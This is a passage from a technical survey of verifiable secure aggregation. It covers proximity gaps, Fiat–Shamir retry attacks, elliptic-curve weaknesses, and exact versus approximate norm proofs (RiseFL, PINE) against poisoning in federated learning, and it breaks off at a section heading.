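A cheater can commit to a string that is not a valid encoding, so the verifier also runs a proximity test, which rejects strings that differ from every valid encoding in more than a fraction δ of their positions. Each random query catches such a string with probability at least δ, so k queries miss it with probability at most (1 − δ)^k. This is the same formula as for spot checks, except that here the designer can make δ large. Reaching an error of 2^−100 takes about 240 queries when δ is 1/4 and 100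 when δ is 1/2.

A large computation involves many encoded strings, and testing each one separately would be slow, so the verifier asks for a random combination of all of them and tests only that. This is safe only if combining the strings doesn't hide a bad one. Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2023) studied the property that prevents this, called the proximity gap. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes it as a rule that, for a suitable δ, either all the combinations are within δ of a valid encoding or most of them are not.

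Mathematicians had proved this rule for Reed–Solomon codes with rate ρ only up to δ = 1 − √ρ, which is 0.293 when ρ is 1/2. Many projects assumed that it held almost up to 1 − ρ, or 0.5. A bad string survives each query with probability √ρ in the proven range, but only about ρ under this assumption. Since ρ = (√ρ)², the assumption halves the number of queries needed at every code rate.

In November 2025, three papers showed that the conjecture is false. One of them, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), lists several widely used proximity tests whose security or efficiency relied on it, including FRI, STIR and WHIR. The rule fails for values of δ close to 1 − ρ, but nobody knows whether it holds for a wide range of other values.

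The effect on performance is modest. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving a system to the proven range would roughly double its proof size and the verifier's work. This is consistent with the query counts, since 200 queries replace 100. Moving only to the nearest value of δ that no one has refuted adds at most 2 or 3 per cent, but the system still relies on a conjecture. The prover's time barely changes in either case because it depends mostly on the length of the encoding.

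A proof for the range in between may take a long time. Crites and Stewart, and one of the other papers, link the question to list decoding, an old open problem about recovering messages from very noisy signals. Designers could instead change the code. Goyal and Guruswami prove gaps of the best possible size for Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points, and for a family that includes folded Reed–Solomon codes, which bundle several values into one symbol. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) continues that work. For proofs that must stay trustworthy for years, doubling the queries seems worthwhile to avoid relying on a conjecture that has already been partly disproved.

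### Replacing the verifier with a hash

The targets of 2^−100 and 2^−128 make sense when the Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's challenge with a hash, because a cheating prover can then retry in private. They would be excessive for a live exchange, in which the verifier can cut off a prover after one failure.

The prover writes a first message, hashes it, and checks whether it can answer the resulting challenge. If it cannot, it changes the message slightly and hashes again. Each attempt succeeds with probability at most s, so T attempts succeed with probability at most about T · s. At a billion hashes a second, one machine can make 2^40 attempts in about 18 minutes, so a check with an error of 2^−40 offers almost no protection. Breaking a check with P4P's 62-bit modulus would take one such machine about 146 years, but a thousand of them would need less than two months. With s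 = 2^−128, even 2^80 attempts succeed with probability at most about 2^−48.

Sequential repetition can be a serious mistake when a hash replaces the verifier. Suppose a protocol has an error of 1/2 and the designer chains forty runs, computing each challenge from everything that came before. A cheater can retry the first run until it gets a challenge it can answer, which takes two attempts on average, and then do the same for each later run. It completes all forty runs after about 80 hashes. If one hash determines all forty challenges at once, the cheater must get forty challenges it can answer in a single attempt, which takes about 2^40 attempts.

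Some designers require more computation for each attempt. The verifier accepts a proof only if it includes a number that gives a hash beginning with, say, 20 zeros in binary. Finding that number takes about a million hashes. An honest prover does this once, but a cheater has to repeat it for every attempt, which adds about 20 bits of security.

The hash must also cover everything the prover could otherwise change later. If it leaves out the commitment to the vector, the prover can compute the challenge first and then choose a vector to suit it. Implementers of several modern proof systems have made this kind of mistake by omitting part of the public statement from the hash.

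Even a careful implementation relies on security proofs that treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary device that gives a new random answer to every new question. A real hash function is a short public program. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), warns that such ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. Researchers had known for years of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with a real hash function, but they had designed all of them to fail.

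In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) attacked a standard protocol for proving that a program produced a certain output. Their cheater picks a program that contains the protocol's hash function. The program uses this function to compute the challenge the prover will receive, then produces values that make a false output pass that particular challenge. They also showed how to turn any program into one that does the same job but allows a false proof, so an auditor who tests only the program's behaviour would not notice the change.

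The attack requires the cheater to have influence over the program, as a company does when it submits its own training code and a proof about it. A hospital that runs code written by the auditor does not have that influence. Proposed defences prevent the program from computing the hash, for example by using a hash function that takes more consecutive steps than the program can perform. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier does not expect the result to lead to real-world breaks. But he thinks it rules out general proofs that the transform is secure, so designers now have to argue for the security of each system separately.

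### If the commitments weaken

More checks cannot make up for a weak commitment. A false claim passes k independent checks with probability at most s^k plus the probability that the prover breaks the commitment, where s is the maximum probability of passing one check if the commitment holds. Repetition lowers only s^k. A prover that can reopen its commitments to other values can pass any number of checks.

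The protection Pedersen commitments give depends on the size of the group. Against the standard curves Curve25519 and P-384, the running time of the best published classical attack grows with the square root of the group's size. It needs about 2^126 steps for Curve25519 and about 2^192 for P-384, which is larger. Faster methods work against the type of group used in P4P's experiments, so that 1024-bit group was already too small by modern standards before the discoveries of 2026.

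On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and code security, and two other agencies issued a statement about the weaknesses that AI companies had found. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. A separate NSA advisory listed methods for operators of sensitive government systems to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda points out that the list covers the common 256-bit curves, including Curve25519, but not P-384 or RSA, an older system based on factoring. He infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, which many of the shortest zero-knowledge proofs use.

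Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure because the same list could have appeared without any new attack, given that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

A better attack would require larger keys. For example, a hypothetical attack that took the cube root of the group size in steps, instead of the square root, would need 2^84 steps against Curve25519 and 2^128 against P-384. A very well-funded attacker could then break Curve25519 but not P-384. New systems that need Pedersen commitments therefore have good reason to use a larger curve, but only as a stopgap, because a large quantum computer would break that too.

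According to the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI, the weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards. But those standards cover encryption and signatures, and offer no direct replacement for commitments that a server can add together. Commitments based on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, can be added this way but are larger. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a new quantum attack on lattice problems, found by an Anthropic model, would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Hash-based proofs do not use discrete logarithms, which is another reason to accept their larger size.

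The urgency also depends on how long a proof has to last. In a live check, a cheating prover has to break the commitment before the exchange ends, so an attack discovered in 2030 cannot help someone cheat in 2026. Stored Fiat–Shamir proofs have no such deadline, so once an attack exists, anyone who can run it can forge a proof and backdate it, unless a trusted record shows when the original appeared.

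The weak point for privacy is the connection between the parties. Pedersen commitments would still hide the data if the curve were broken, but hospitals that split their updates between two servers usually send the shares over encrypted links. If those links rely on a 256-bit curve, an eavesdropper who recorded both shares could decrypt them after the curve is broken and add them to recover the update. Valsorda therefore puts moving to post-quantum key exchange, which protects such links, ahead of replacing signatures.

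## Proving that a hidden vector is small

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so one very large update can dominate the result without anyone noticing. Suppose two honest hospitals send (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and a third sends (−300, 400). The sum is (−298.6, 401.4), which is almost exactly what the third hospital sent. If no update may be longer than 1, the longest update the third hospital can send in that direction is (−0.6, 0.8). The sum is then (0.8, 2.2), which still reflects the honest updates.

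*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) notes that many published attacks on federated learning scale up an update in this way. A norm bound, which limits the length of each vector, stops such attacks, but the hospital has to prove that it obeys the bound without showing its update. The obvious method needs a separate proof for the square of each hidden entry, so it is slow for a large model. Random challenges can again make this faster, but in the simplest versions a vector slightly over the limit can still pass.

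### Estimating a length from projections

The inner product of a vector d with a random challenge vector c tends to be larger in magnitude when d is longer. Suppose each entry of c is independently −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The square of c·d is then, on average, half the squared length of d. For d = (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25, the challenge (1, −1) gives 1, (0, 1) gives 16 and (1, 1) gives 49, and the average over random challenges is 12.5. Because single results vary this much, a good estimate of the length requires averaging many of them.

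Duan and Canny built a norm proof on random projections in 2007 and 2008, and P4P uses it once, at the start of a computation. As in the consistency check, the user needs to commit only to the projections. With N challenges of the kind just described, the user would prove that the squares of the N projections add up to at most N·L²/2, the average sum for a vector of length L.

With fifty projections, this threshold stops vectors far over the limit but is unreliable near it. If the vector's entries are of similar size, a vector of length 1.5L passes about once in 4,000 attempts, but one of length 1.2L passes about 5 per cent of the time. An honest user's vector can also fail, about once in 150 attempts if its length is 0.8L and nearly half the time if its length is exactly L. The servers therefore have to set L well above the length they expect from honest users.

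The proof requires little computation and communication. According to Duan and colleagues, the number of slow cryptographic operations grows with the logarithm of the vector's length, so it roughly doubles between a thousand entries and a million. Each user sends less than 50 kilobytes for the proof, compared with under 100 bytes for the consistency check that P4P repeats in every round.

### RiseFL step by step

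RiseFL has only one server, so nobody holds a second share, and the hospital must commit to every entry of its update. Zhu and colleagues focused on making every step after the commitment efficient. One round of training works as follows.

1. Commit. The hospital picks a single random number r for the whole update. It commits to entry number l, written u_l, as g^(u_l) · w_l^r, where each entry has its own public group element w_l. It also publishes g^r and splits r among the hospitals with Shamir's scheme. For example, a hospital with r = 10 might draw the polynomial 10 − 7x, so that the three shares are 3, −4 and −11. Further published values let each recipient check its share.
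2. Challenge. The server publishes a random number. Everyone hashes it together with all the hospitals' public keys, and uses the result as the seed for k challenge vectors. Their entries follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, scaled up and rounded to whole numbers.
3. Project. The hospital computes the inner product of its update with each challenge vector and commits to the k results. The server can check these commitments against the ones from step 1, as in the test for equal vectors.
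4. Prove. The hospital commits to the square of each result and proves that the squares are correct. It also proves that the results are small enough not to wrap around when squared. Anyone can now multiply the commitments to get a commitment to the sum of the squares. The hospital finishes by proving that this sum is at most B²γ, where B is the norm bound and γ is a constant that allows for chance.
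5. Add up. The server multiplies the commitments of all the hospitals that passed. The hospitals send it enough shares to recover the sum of their r's, which it uses to remove the random part. For each entry, it is left with g raised to the sum of the updates. These sums are small numbers, so a search finds them.

RiseFL typically needs at least a thousand challenge vectors. Like P4P, it generates them from a shared seed so that they don't have to be sent. Hashing the public keys into the seed also limits the server's control over the vectors. A server that could choose them freely might pick (1, 0, ..., 0) every time and learn the approximate size of one entry of the hidden vector.

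Most of the speed comes from step 3. Computing a commitment to each of the k inner products from the entry commitments takes one exponentiation per model parameter. But the part that depends on the w's is the same for every hospital, so the server computes it once and sends it to all of them. The hospitals test all k of the server's values at once with a random combination, so they don't have to trust the server to compute them correctly. The server tests each hospital's k commitments in the same way.

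RiseFL must also handle hospitals that send bad shares or make false accusations. It assumes that at most m hospitals are malicious, and that m is less than half of the total. The server excludes any hospital that accuses more than m others, or that more than m others accuse, because neither can be true of an honest hospital. For the remaining accusations, the server asks for the disputed shares and checks them itself.

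### How far over the limit a vector can go

The constant γ comes from the chi-square distribution. The inner product of a fixed vector u with a standard normal challenge is normal, with a standard deviation equal to the length of u. If the server adds up k squared inner products and divides by the squared length of u, the result is therefore distributed like the sum of the squares of k independent standard normal numbers. This is the chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom. Its mean is k, regardless of the direction of u or the number of entries in u.

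For u = (3, 4), the challenges (0.5, −1.2) and (1.1, 0.3) give inner products of −3.3 and 4.5. Their squares add up to 31.14, and dividing by 25 gives about 1.25. Other pairs of challenges would give other values, with an average of 2.

Zhu and colleagues choose γ so that a chi-square number exceeds it with a probability of only 2^−128, so an honest hospital, whose update is no longer than B, almost never fails. With 1,000 projections, γ has to be about 1,700, 70 per cent above the mean. If a hospital's update is 30 per cent longer than B, its squared length is about 1.7 times B². Its test result is then at the threshold on average, so it still passes about half the time.

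The table gives the lengths at which an update passes with three probabilities, calculated from chi-square quantiles and ignoring the tiny effect of rounding. The last column gives Zhu and colleagues' figure for the largest expected damage a cheater can do, where expected damage is the length of a false update times its chance of passing. Under an exact check, this maximum would be 1.00 B.

| Projections k | γ | Passes 99% of the time | Passes half the time | Passes 1% of the time | Largest expected damage |
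|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,700 | 1.24 B | 1.30 B | 1.38 B | 1.24 B |
| 3,000 | about 4,130 | 1.14 B | 1.17 B | 1.21 B | 1.13 B |
| 9,000 | about 10,870 | 1.08 B | 1.10 B | 1.12 B | 1.08 B |

More projections make the test sharper, but slowly. The excess length at which a vector passes half the time shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so halving it takes four times as many projections. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 850,000 projections, nearly as many as there are entries in a model with a million parameters. It never reaches zero, because random projections only estimate the length. With a single projection and the same protection for honest hospitals, an update a hundred times too long would pass about one time in ten.

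Most of the tolerance protects honest hospitals from being wrongly rejected. With 1,000 projections, accepting a one-in-a-million chance of rejecting an honest update would lower the length that passes half the time from 1.30 B to 1.11 B. Occasional wrong rejections might do little harm to the result. When Duan and colleagues made random users drop out of each round of P4P, the computation converged without noticeable loss of accuracy even with half of the users missing. But a failed check reveals something about the hospital's update, so the extremely low failure rate also protects privacy.

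The tolerance seems a minor drawback, because a server that chooses B has to guess how long honest updates will be, and its guess could easily be off by more than 24 per cent.

### What exact proofs cost

An exact proof has to deal with wraparound, because arithmetic on committed and secret-shared numbers is modular and a huge sum of squares can look small. *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (Chen and Patton, 2024) gives the example of the vector (99, 0, 7). The squares of its entries add up to 9,850, far above a limit of 10, but a check modulo 23 would accept the vector because 9,850 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23.

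The usual remedy is to prove that every entry is small, so that the sum of squares cannot reach the modulus. Zhu and colleagues compared RiseFL with three systems that do this. RoFL proves that each entry lies within a range, which takes more work as the number of bits grows. ACORN uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so a client can prove that a number is not negative by supplying four squares that add up to it, without splitting it into bits. In EIFFeL, each client splits every bit of every entry among all the other clients, who check the proof together.

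The comparison used 100 clients, up to 10 of which could be malicious, and one processor thread on each side. These are the results for a model with 100,000 parameters, where RiseFL used 1,000 projections.

| System | Time per client | Server time | Communication per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
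| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |

RiseFL is much faster for the client, but ACORN sends less than a tenth as much data. RiseFL turns each 16-bit entry into a 256-bit commitment, which makes the upload 16 times as large as the update itself. EIFFeL's server does little work, but only because the clients do the checking.

The advantage depends on the model having many more parameters than there are projections. With 1,000 parameters, a RiseFL client needs 1.6 seconds and an ACORN client 2.6. With a million, RiseFL requires 79 seconds per client, 22 minutes on the server and 31 megabytes of communication per client. The other three systems ran out of memory at that size on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

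Some features of the test favoured RiseFL. ACORN can check many clients in one batch, which greatly reduces the server's work when few of them cheat. Zhu and colleagues left out batch checking because it helps little when a tenth of the clients are malicious. They also had to write their own version of EIFFeL because its code was not public. On the other hand, RiseFL and EIFFeL guarantee that the server can still finish the sum when clients misbehave, while ACORN and RoFL do not.

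Even RiseFL is far from handling a large language model. At 32 bytes per parameter, the commitments for a model with a billion parameters would take 32 gigabytes per client in every round.

### PINE

With two servers that do not collude, an exact proof can add almost nothing to the client's upload. In earlier two-server systems, the client shared every bit of every entry as a separate large number, which made the upload at least 16 times as big. PINE (Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement), by Rothblum and colleagues, avoids this.

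PINE lets wraparound happen and then tests for it. The client first uses a known, efficient method to prove that the sum of its squared entries is within the limit modulo q, where q is the size of the number system. The true sum must then be either within the limit or at least q, in which case it has wrapped around. In a typical setup, the limit on the length is 2^15 and q is about 2^64, so a vector that wraps around must have a length of at least 2^32, more than 100,000 times the limit.

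A crude test can tell two such cases apart. The servers draw a random vector with entries −1, 0 and 1, in the same proportions as before, and the client proves that the inner product of this vector with the hidden one lies in a fixed range around zero. If the hidden vector is within the limit, the inner product almost always falls in that range. If the sum of squares has wrapped around, it does so with probability at most 1/2. PINE uses the random projection only to rule out wraparound and compares the sum of squares with the limit exactly, using ordinary arithmetic, so it has no tolerance zone like RiseFL's.

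The client repeats the test r times and must pass a fixed fraction of the repetitions, such as three quarters. By Rothblum and colleagues' formula, a vector that wraps around then passes with probability at most e^(−r/8), so 278 repetitions are enough for an error of 2^−50. For each repetition, the client also secret-shares a bit that records whether the test passed. The servers check that enough of the bits are 1 without learning which ones, since knowing which repetitions failed would reveal something about the vector.

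In Chen and Patton's specification, two random bits determine each entry of a test vector: 00 gives −1, 11 gives 1, and the other two combinations give 0. A client that passes too few repetitions by chance draws new vectors and tries again.

PINE normally uses the Fiat–Shamir transform, which also lets a cheating client retry, so Rothblum and colleagues advise choosing a smaller error. An error of 2^−100 roughly doubles the proof's overhead.

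The proof already adds little to the client's upload. The table shows the increase when each entry takes 64 bits and the soundness and zero-knowledge errors are both 2^−50.

| Entries in the vector | Upload without a proof | Added by PINE | Added by earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 KB | 22% | over 1,500% |
| 100,000 | 800 KB | 3.2% | over 1,500% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 MB | 0.49% | over 1,500% |
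| 10,000,000 | 80 MB | 0.13% | over 1,500% |

For a vector with a million entries, the proof adds about 39 kilobytes. Rothblum and colleagues also found that the client and servers needed 10 to 100 times less computing time than with the earlier method.

PINE criticises approximate tests. In an earlier two-server protocol that shares an author with PINE, a vector 50 times the limit could pass, even if the designer tolerated a 1 per cent error in both directions. This objection is weak against RiseFL, where a vector only 1.4 times the limit passes about once in a thousand attempts. The better reason to prefer PINE is that its test is exact with almost no extra overhead. But PINE needs two organisations that everyone trusts not to collude, and hospitals that can find only one server operator would have to use something like RiseFL.

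### Standards, larger models and weak curves

Junye Chen of Apple and Christopher Patton of Cloudflare started to turn PINE into a specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Their first draft, from March 2024, left out some details, such as how to turn decimal numbers into field elements, for which it referred engineers to the reference code. A second version, IETF's *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement* (2024), followed in September. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that are not standards and that expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

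Once the proof adds less than 1 per cent, most of the communication comes from uploading the vector itself. Sending 64 bits per parameter for a billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes in each round. *PREAMBLE* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-server method that reduces this communication and keeps computation efficient for block-sparse vectors, whose nonzero entries fall into a small number of clusters. Updates that change every parameter would not benefit directly.

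The elliptic-curve weaknesses revealed in December 2026 affect RiseFL more than PINE, because Zhu and colleagues implemented RiseFL with Curve25519. If that curve were broken, a hospital could pass the check with an oversized update.

An attacker who could compute discrete logarithms would also break RiseFL's privacy, even though ordinary Pedersen commitments would stay private. In step 1, each hospital publishes g^r alongside its commitments. The attacker could find r from this value, remove the random part from every commitment and recover the whole update. This would also work on stored messages from earlier rounds. PINE's proof relies on secret sharing and a hash function, so the same attacker would threaten only the encrypted links between the client and the servers.

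### What a norm bound achieves

With a bound in place, an attacker who wants more influence has to control more participants. The influence of a few participants under the attacker's control depends on the computation and on how the honest vectors relate to each other.

Duan and colleagues' bound for P4P, 2√(cheaters/users), limits the total change in the singular values relative to their overall size. By a classical result in matrix theory, the singular values cannot change by more, in total, than the matrix itself does. If each cheater changes one row by at most L, the matrix changes by at most L times the square root of the number of cheaters. If the lengths of the honest rows are spread evenly between 0 and L, their average is L/2, so the overall size of the matrix is at least about L/2 times the square root of the number of users. Dividing the maximum change by this minimum size gives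 the bound. The proof also assumes that cheaters are a small minority. Allowing for false vectors that point the opposite way doubles the bound, to 40 per cent for one cheater in a hundred.

A limit on the total error can also allow a large error in one place. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are cheaters, and they all submit the same vector of length L, with high ratings for films that nobody else has rated. They create a false pattern of taste with a singular value of 10L. If the honest ratings consist of 100 equally strong patterns, each has a singular value of about 5.7L. The false pattern is then the strongest in the data, even though every user has obeyed the length limit and the total error is well within the theorem's bound.

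The same arithmetic applies to model updates. If 9,900 honest phones send updates of length L in unrelated directions, the updates mostly cancel out, and their sum has a length of about 99L. A hundred attackers who send updates of length L in the same direction contribute 100L. In practice, the attack is harder because honest phones are training the same model, so their updates share a common direction. But attackers can aim for a change that honest updates hardly affect, such as the model's behaviour on a rare type of input. Researchers have planted backdoors this way with updates that stay within a norm bound.

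Honest updates usually get shorter as training progresses. If B stays fixed and ends up at ten times their typical length, one cheater can have as much influence as ten honest participants. The server can lower B over time, but if B is too low, honest hospitals have to shrink their updates to fit and the model learns more slowly.

Zhu and colleagues tested RiseFL in simulations with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. The clients trained models on two sets of abdominal CT images and on a table of forest data. The malicious clients used four common attacks: reversing and enlarging their updates, enlarging them without reversing, adding random noise, and training on false labels. Models trained with RiseFL were more accurate than models trained with no check, and their learning curves were very close to those of models trained with an exact check on visible updates.

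These results support the claim that RiseFL's tolerance does little harm. They are weaker evidence that a norm bound stops a careful attacker, because none of the four attacks, as Zhu and colleagues describe them, tailors its updates to the bound. Two of them make the update longer, which is what the check detects.

Rothblum and colleagues accept that no method can completely prevent poisoning. They argue that norm bounds still limit what each malicious client can do, and cite earlier studies in which a bound was effective against a large family of realistic attacks. This argument is reasonable when attackers control only a few participants, but much weaker if one person can register thousands of fake phones, because the bound applies to each phone separately.

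RiseFL can also restrict an update's direction. The server publishes a reference vector v, which it might compute from a small trusted dataset. In the "sphere" defence, each hospital commits to the difference between its update and v, and proves that this difference is short. In the cosine defence, it proves that the angle between its update and v is small enough. Both reduce to the same kind of length check, so they need few changes to the protocol. They restrict attackers further, but they could also exclude an honest hospital whose patients differ from those in the server's dataset, even though that hospital's data may be the most useful to the model.

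## What the checks themselves can leak

A verifier that sees enough responses to its challenges can work out the secret vector. Suppose a hospital's update is (3, 8) and the hospital returns its responses in the clear. The challenge (2, 5) gives 6 + 40 = 46, and the challenge (1, 3) gives 3 + 24 = 27. The server then has two equations, 2a₁ + 5a₂ = 46 and a₁ + 3a₂ = 27. Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives a₂ = 8, so a₁ = 3.

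In general, m responses determine a vector with m entries, as long as no challenge is a combination of the others. Far fewer can be enough for most real vectors, because they are far from random. For example, a user who has given one to five stars to 20 films out of a million has one of about 4 × 10^115 possible vectors. Each response modulo a 62-bit prime rules out all but about one in 4.6 × 10^18 of the wrong ones, so seven responses almost certainly leave only the true vector. Finding that vector could take a lot of computation, but a server needs only one response to test a guess.

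### Hiding the response

The usual remedy is for the prover to commit to each response and prove only the fact the verifier needs, as in the equality test and RiseFL's norm test, so that the verifier never sees the responses.

With two servers, a response can sometimes be safe to send in the clear because the recipient can predict it. Rothblum and colleagues consider a claim that some public combination of the hidden entries equals z. Each server computes the combination on its own shares and sends the result to the other. If z is 19 and server A gets 70, server B must get 50 modulo 101 for the claim to hold. Server A can calculate that itself, so it learns nothing from receiving the 50.

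If the claim is false, B sends some other number and A learns the true value. Zero knowledge protects only provers whose claims are true, so a cheater may lose its privacy when caught.

### When the verifier chooses the question

Even if the response is hidden, the result of the check can leak private data when the verifier picks the challenge. In Zhu and colleagues' example of a server that always picks (1, 0, ..., 0), the squared responses to 1,000 challenges would add up to 1,000 times the square of the update's first entry. A pass would show that the entry is no larger than about 1.3 B, where B is the norm bound, but this is true of every honest update. The server would learn more from (20, 0, ..., 0), because the hospital would pass only if the entry was below about 0.065 B.

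RiseFL prevents this by deriving the challenges from a hashed seed that the server does not fully control. A dishonest server could still try many random numbers and keep the seed most useful to it. But every seed produces vectors with a million entries drawn from a normal distribution, so the chance of finding one close to (1, 0, ..., 0) is negligible.

Some audits need the verifier to choose the test data. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a company commits to a language model, and an auditor then picks texts to test it on. The company proves the model's loss on those texts, which measures how badly the model predicts them. If a hash picked the texts, the auditor could not test the abilities it cares about.

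The proof hides the model's weights but reveals the loss to the auditor. An unusually low loss on a single text is a common sign that the text was in the training data. Liang and colleagues list this membership test as one use of their system. An auditor could therefore submit a patient's letter and learn whether the company had probably trained on it, all while following the procedure as the privacy guarantee assumes. The company could reveal less by insisting on large batches of texts and proving only that the total loss lies in an agreed range.

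### Guessable data

A commitment to guessable data needs a random blinder, such as the r in a Pedersen commitment. A date of birth in the past century is one of about 36,500 values. If a hospital publishes a plain hash of a patient's, a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can find the date in under 40 microseconds. A Pedersen commitment without the random factor h^r would be just as insecure. In the toy group modulo 23, the commitment to 5 would be 2^5, which is 9, and anyone could find the exponent by listing the eleven powers of 2.

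Reusing a blinder can undo this protection. RiseFL uses one r for a whole update, which is safe only because each entry has its own group element w_l. If all the entries shared one h, dividing one commitment by another would cancel h^r and leave g^(u₁ − u₂). Entries have 16 bits, so the server could find the difference by trying about 131,000 values. After doing this for every entry, it would know the whole update except for a constant added to every entry. The hospital also needs a new r in each round, because otherwise dividing an entry's commitments from two rounds would reveal how much the entry had changed.

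### Accepting a small leak

Some designers let a little information through to avoid the work of committing to responses and proving facts about them. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022) describes a norm check in which the client's only task is to split its vector, of length at most 1, between two or more servers. With two servers, the check works as follows.

1. The servers draw k random challenge vectors.
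2. Each server projects its share onto every challenge and adds normally distributed noise to the results.
3. Server B sends its noisy results to server A, which adds them to its own. This gives A noisy projections of the client's vector.
4. Server A accepts the vector if the list of k numbers, taken as a vector itself, is short enough.

Projecting before adding noise reduces the total noise. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in each entry has a length of about 1,000σ across a million entries, but only about 10σ across 100 projections.

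Talwar calls the guarantee differential zero knowledge, after differential privacy, the standard way to measure how much a published statistic reveals about one person. It compares the real messages with simulated ones that do not depend on the client's vector. For every event E, such as "the first number is above 5", the guarantee requires

P(E with real messages) ≤ e^ε · P(E with simulated messages) + δ,

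and the same with real and simulated swapped. The number ε limits how far the messages can shift any probability, and δ allows for rare events that break this limit. If both are zero, the definition becomes perfect zero knowledge, in which real and simulated messages have the same distribution. If only ε is zero, it becomes statistical zero knowledge, in which the two distributions differ by at most δ.

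Suppose ε is 0.1 and a server initially assigns equal probability to two vectors. Leaving δ aside, the probability of any given messages under each vector is within a factor of e^0.1 of their probability in the same simulation. The probabilities under the two vectors are therefore within a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, of each other, so the check can raise the probability the server assigns to one of the vectors from 50 per cent to at most 55 per cent.

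This protection requires a lot of noise. For ε = 1, δ = 10^−6 and 100 projections, Talwar's formula gives a standard deviation of about 11, while the projections of an honest vector are typically 0.1 or less, so the test can detect only vectors that are far too long. PINE criticised this protocol because it could accept a vector 50 times the limit.

The challenges must also be random. If server A chose them to lie in the direction it expected the client's vector to point, the projections would be much larger than usual and the noise might not hide them. In Talwar's solution, the servers generate the challenges from shared randomness.

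PINE has a differential version too, which still enforces the exact limit. With ε = 0.1, it adds 4.77 per cent to the upload for a vector with 10,000 entries, compared with 22 per cent for the standard version. For a million entries, it adds 0.32 per cent, compared with 0.49 per cent, a saving that hardly justifies a leak. For ten million, the differential version needs larger numbers for every entry, and its overhead rises to 12.63 per cent, compared with 0.13 per cent for the standard version.

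### How leaks add up

When a client goes through several checks, the values of ε add up, and so do the values of δ. Ten checks with ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1, which could raise the server's confidence from 50 per cent to as much as 88 per cent. After fifty checks, that upper limit is above 99.99 per cent, so the guarantee gives almost no protection. These are worst cases, and sharper theorems show that the total of many small losses grows more like the square root of the number of checks. But training can take thousands of rounds, and although a hospital's update changes each time, it always depends on the same patients.

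Repeating a check is the standard way to catch more cheaters, but it weakens privacy whenever each check leaks a little. If a check has a soundness error of 1/2 and an ε of 0.1, forty repetitions lower the error to 2^−40 but raise the total ε to 4. To bring the total back to 0.1, the servers would have to add forty times as much noise to each check, which would make each check worse at detecting cheaters.

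Perfect zero knowledge avoids this problem because each check leaks nothing, so forty checks also leak nothing. With statistical zero knowledge, the errors add up, but each can be tiny. A million checks with an error of 2^−50 each have a total error of less than one in a billion. Reducing that error further usually takes little extra work, whereas halving ε means doubling the noise.

In PINE, running more random tests reduces both the soundness error and the zero-knowledge error. The servers never learn which tests an honest client failed. They don't learn how many it failed either, because the client always marks exactly a quarter of the tests as failed, including some that passed if necessary. The only remaining privacy risk is that more than a quarter of the tests fail, which becomes less likely as the number of tests grows.

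Whether the repetitions run in sequence or in parallel can also affect privacy. In a protocol with a one-bit challenge, a typical simulator guesses the bit, prepares a matching conversation, and starts again if the verifier picks the other bit. Simulating forty runs takes about 80 attempts in sequence but about 2^40 in parallel, because the simulator must guess all the bits at once. *Certified Everlasting Zero-Knowledge Proof for QMA* (2021) repeats an earlier result that sequential repetition preserves zero knowledge. *Perfect zero knowledge for quantum multiprover interactive proofs* (2019) states that parallel repetition does not preserve it in general. The danger comes from verifiers that choose their challenges to learn more, and parallel repetition is safe if the verifier draws them honestly, according to *The Knowledge Complexity of Quantum Problems* (2025).

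Leaky proofs may still be useful. Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions*, measure a proof by the sum of its completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge errors. If the sum is 1, choosing at random among three actions does just as well. For errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the verifier rejects without looking 20 per cent of the time and accepts without looking 30 per cent of the time, and the prover hands over its secret the other 50 per cent of the time. A proof whose errors add up to clearly less than 1 achieves something that this random choice cannot. The paper shows that, under a mild assumption about hard problems, the existence of such weak proofs implies that standard ones exist, at least for proofs that consist of a single message. The conversion takes more elaborate methods than repeating the proof, and the result is theoretical,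 so it does not make a leaky norm check safe in practice.

### What stays visible

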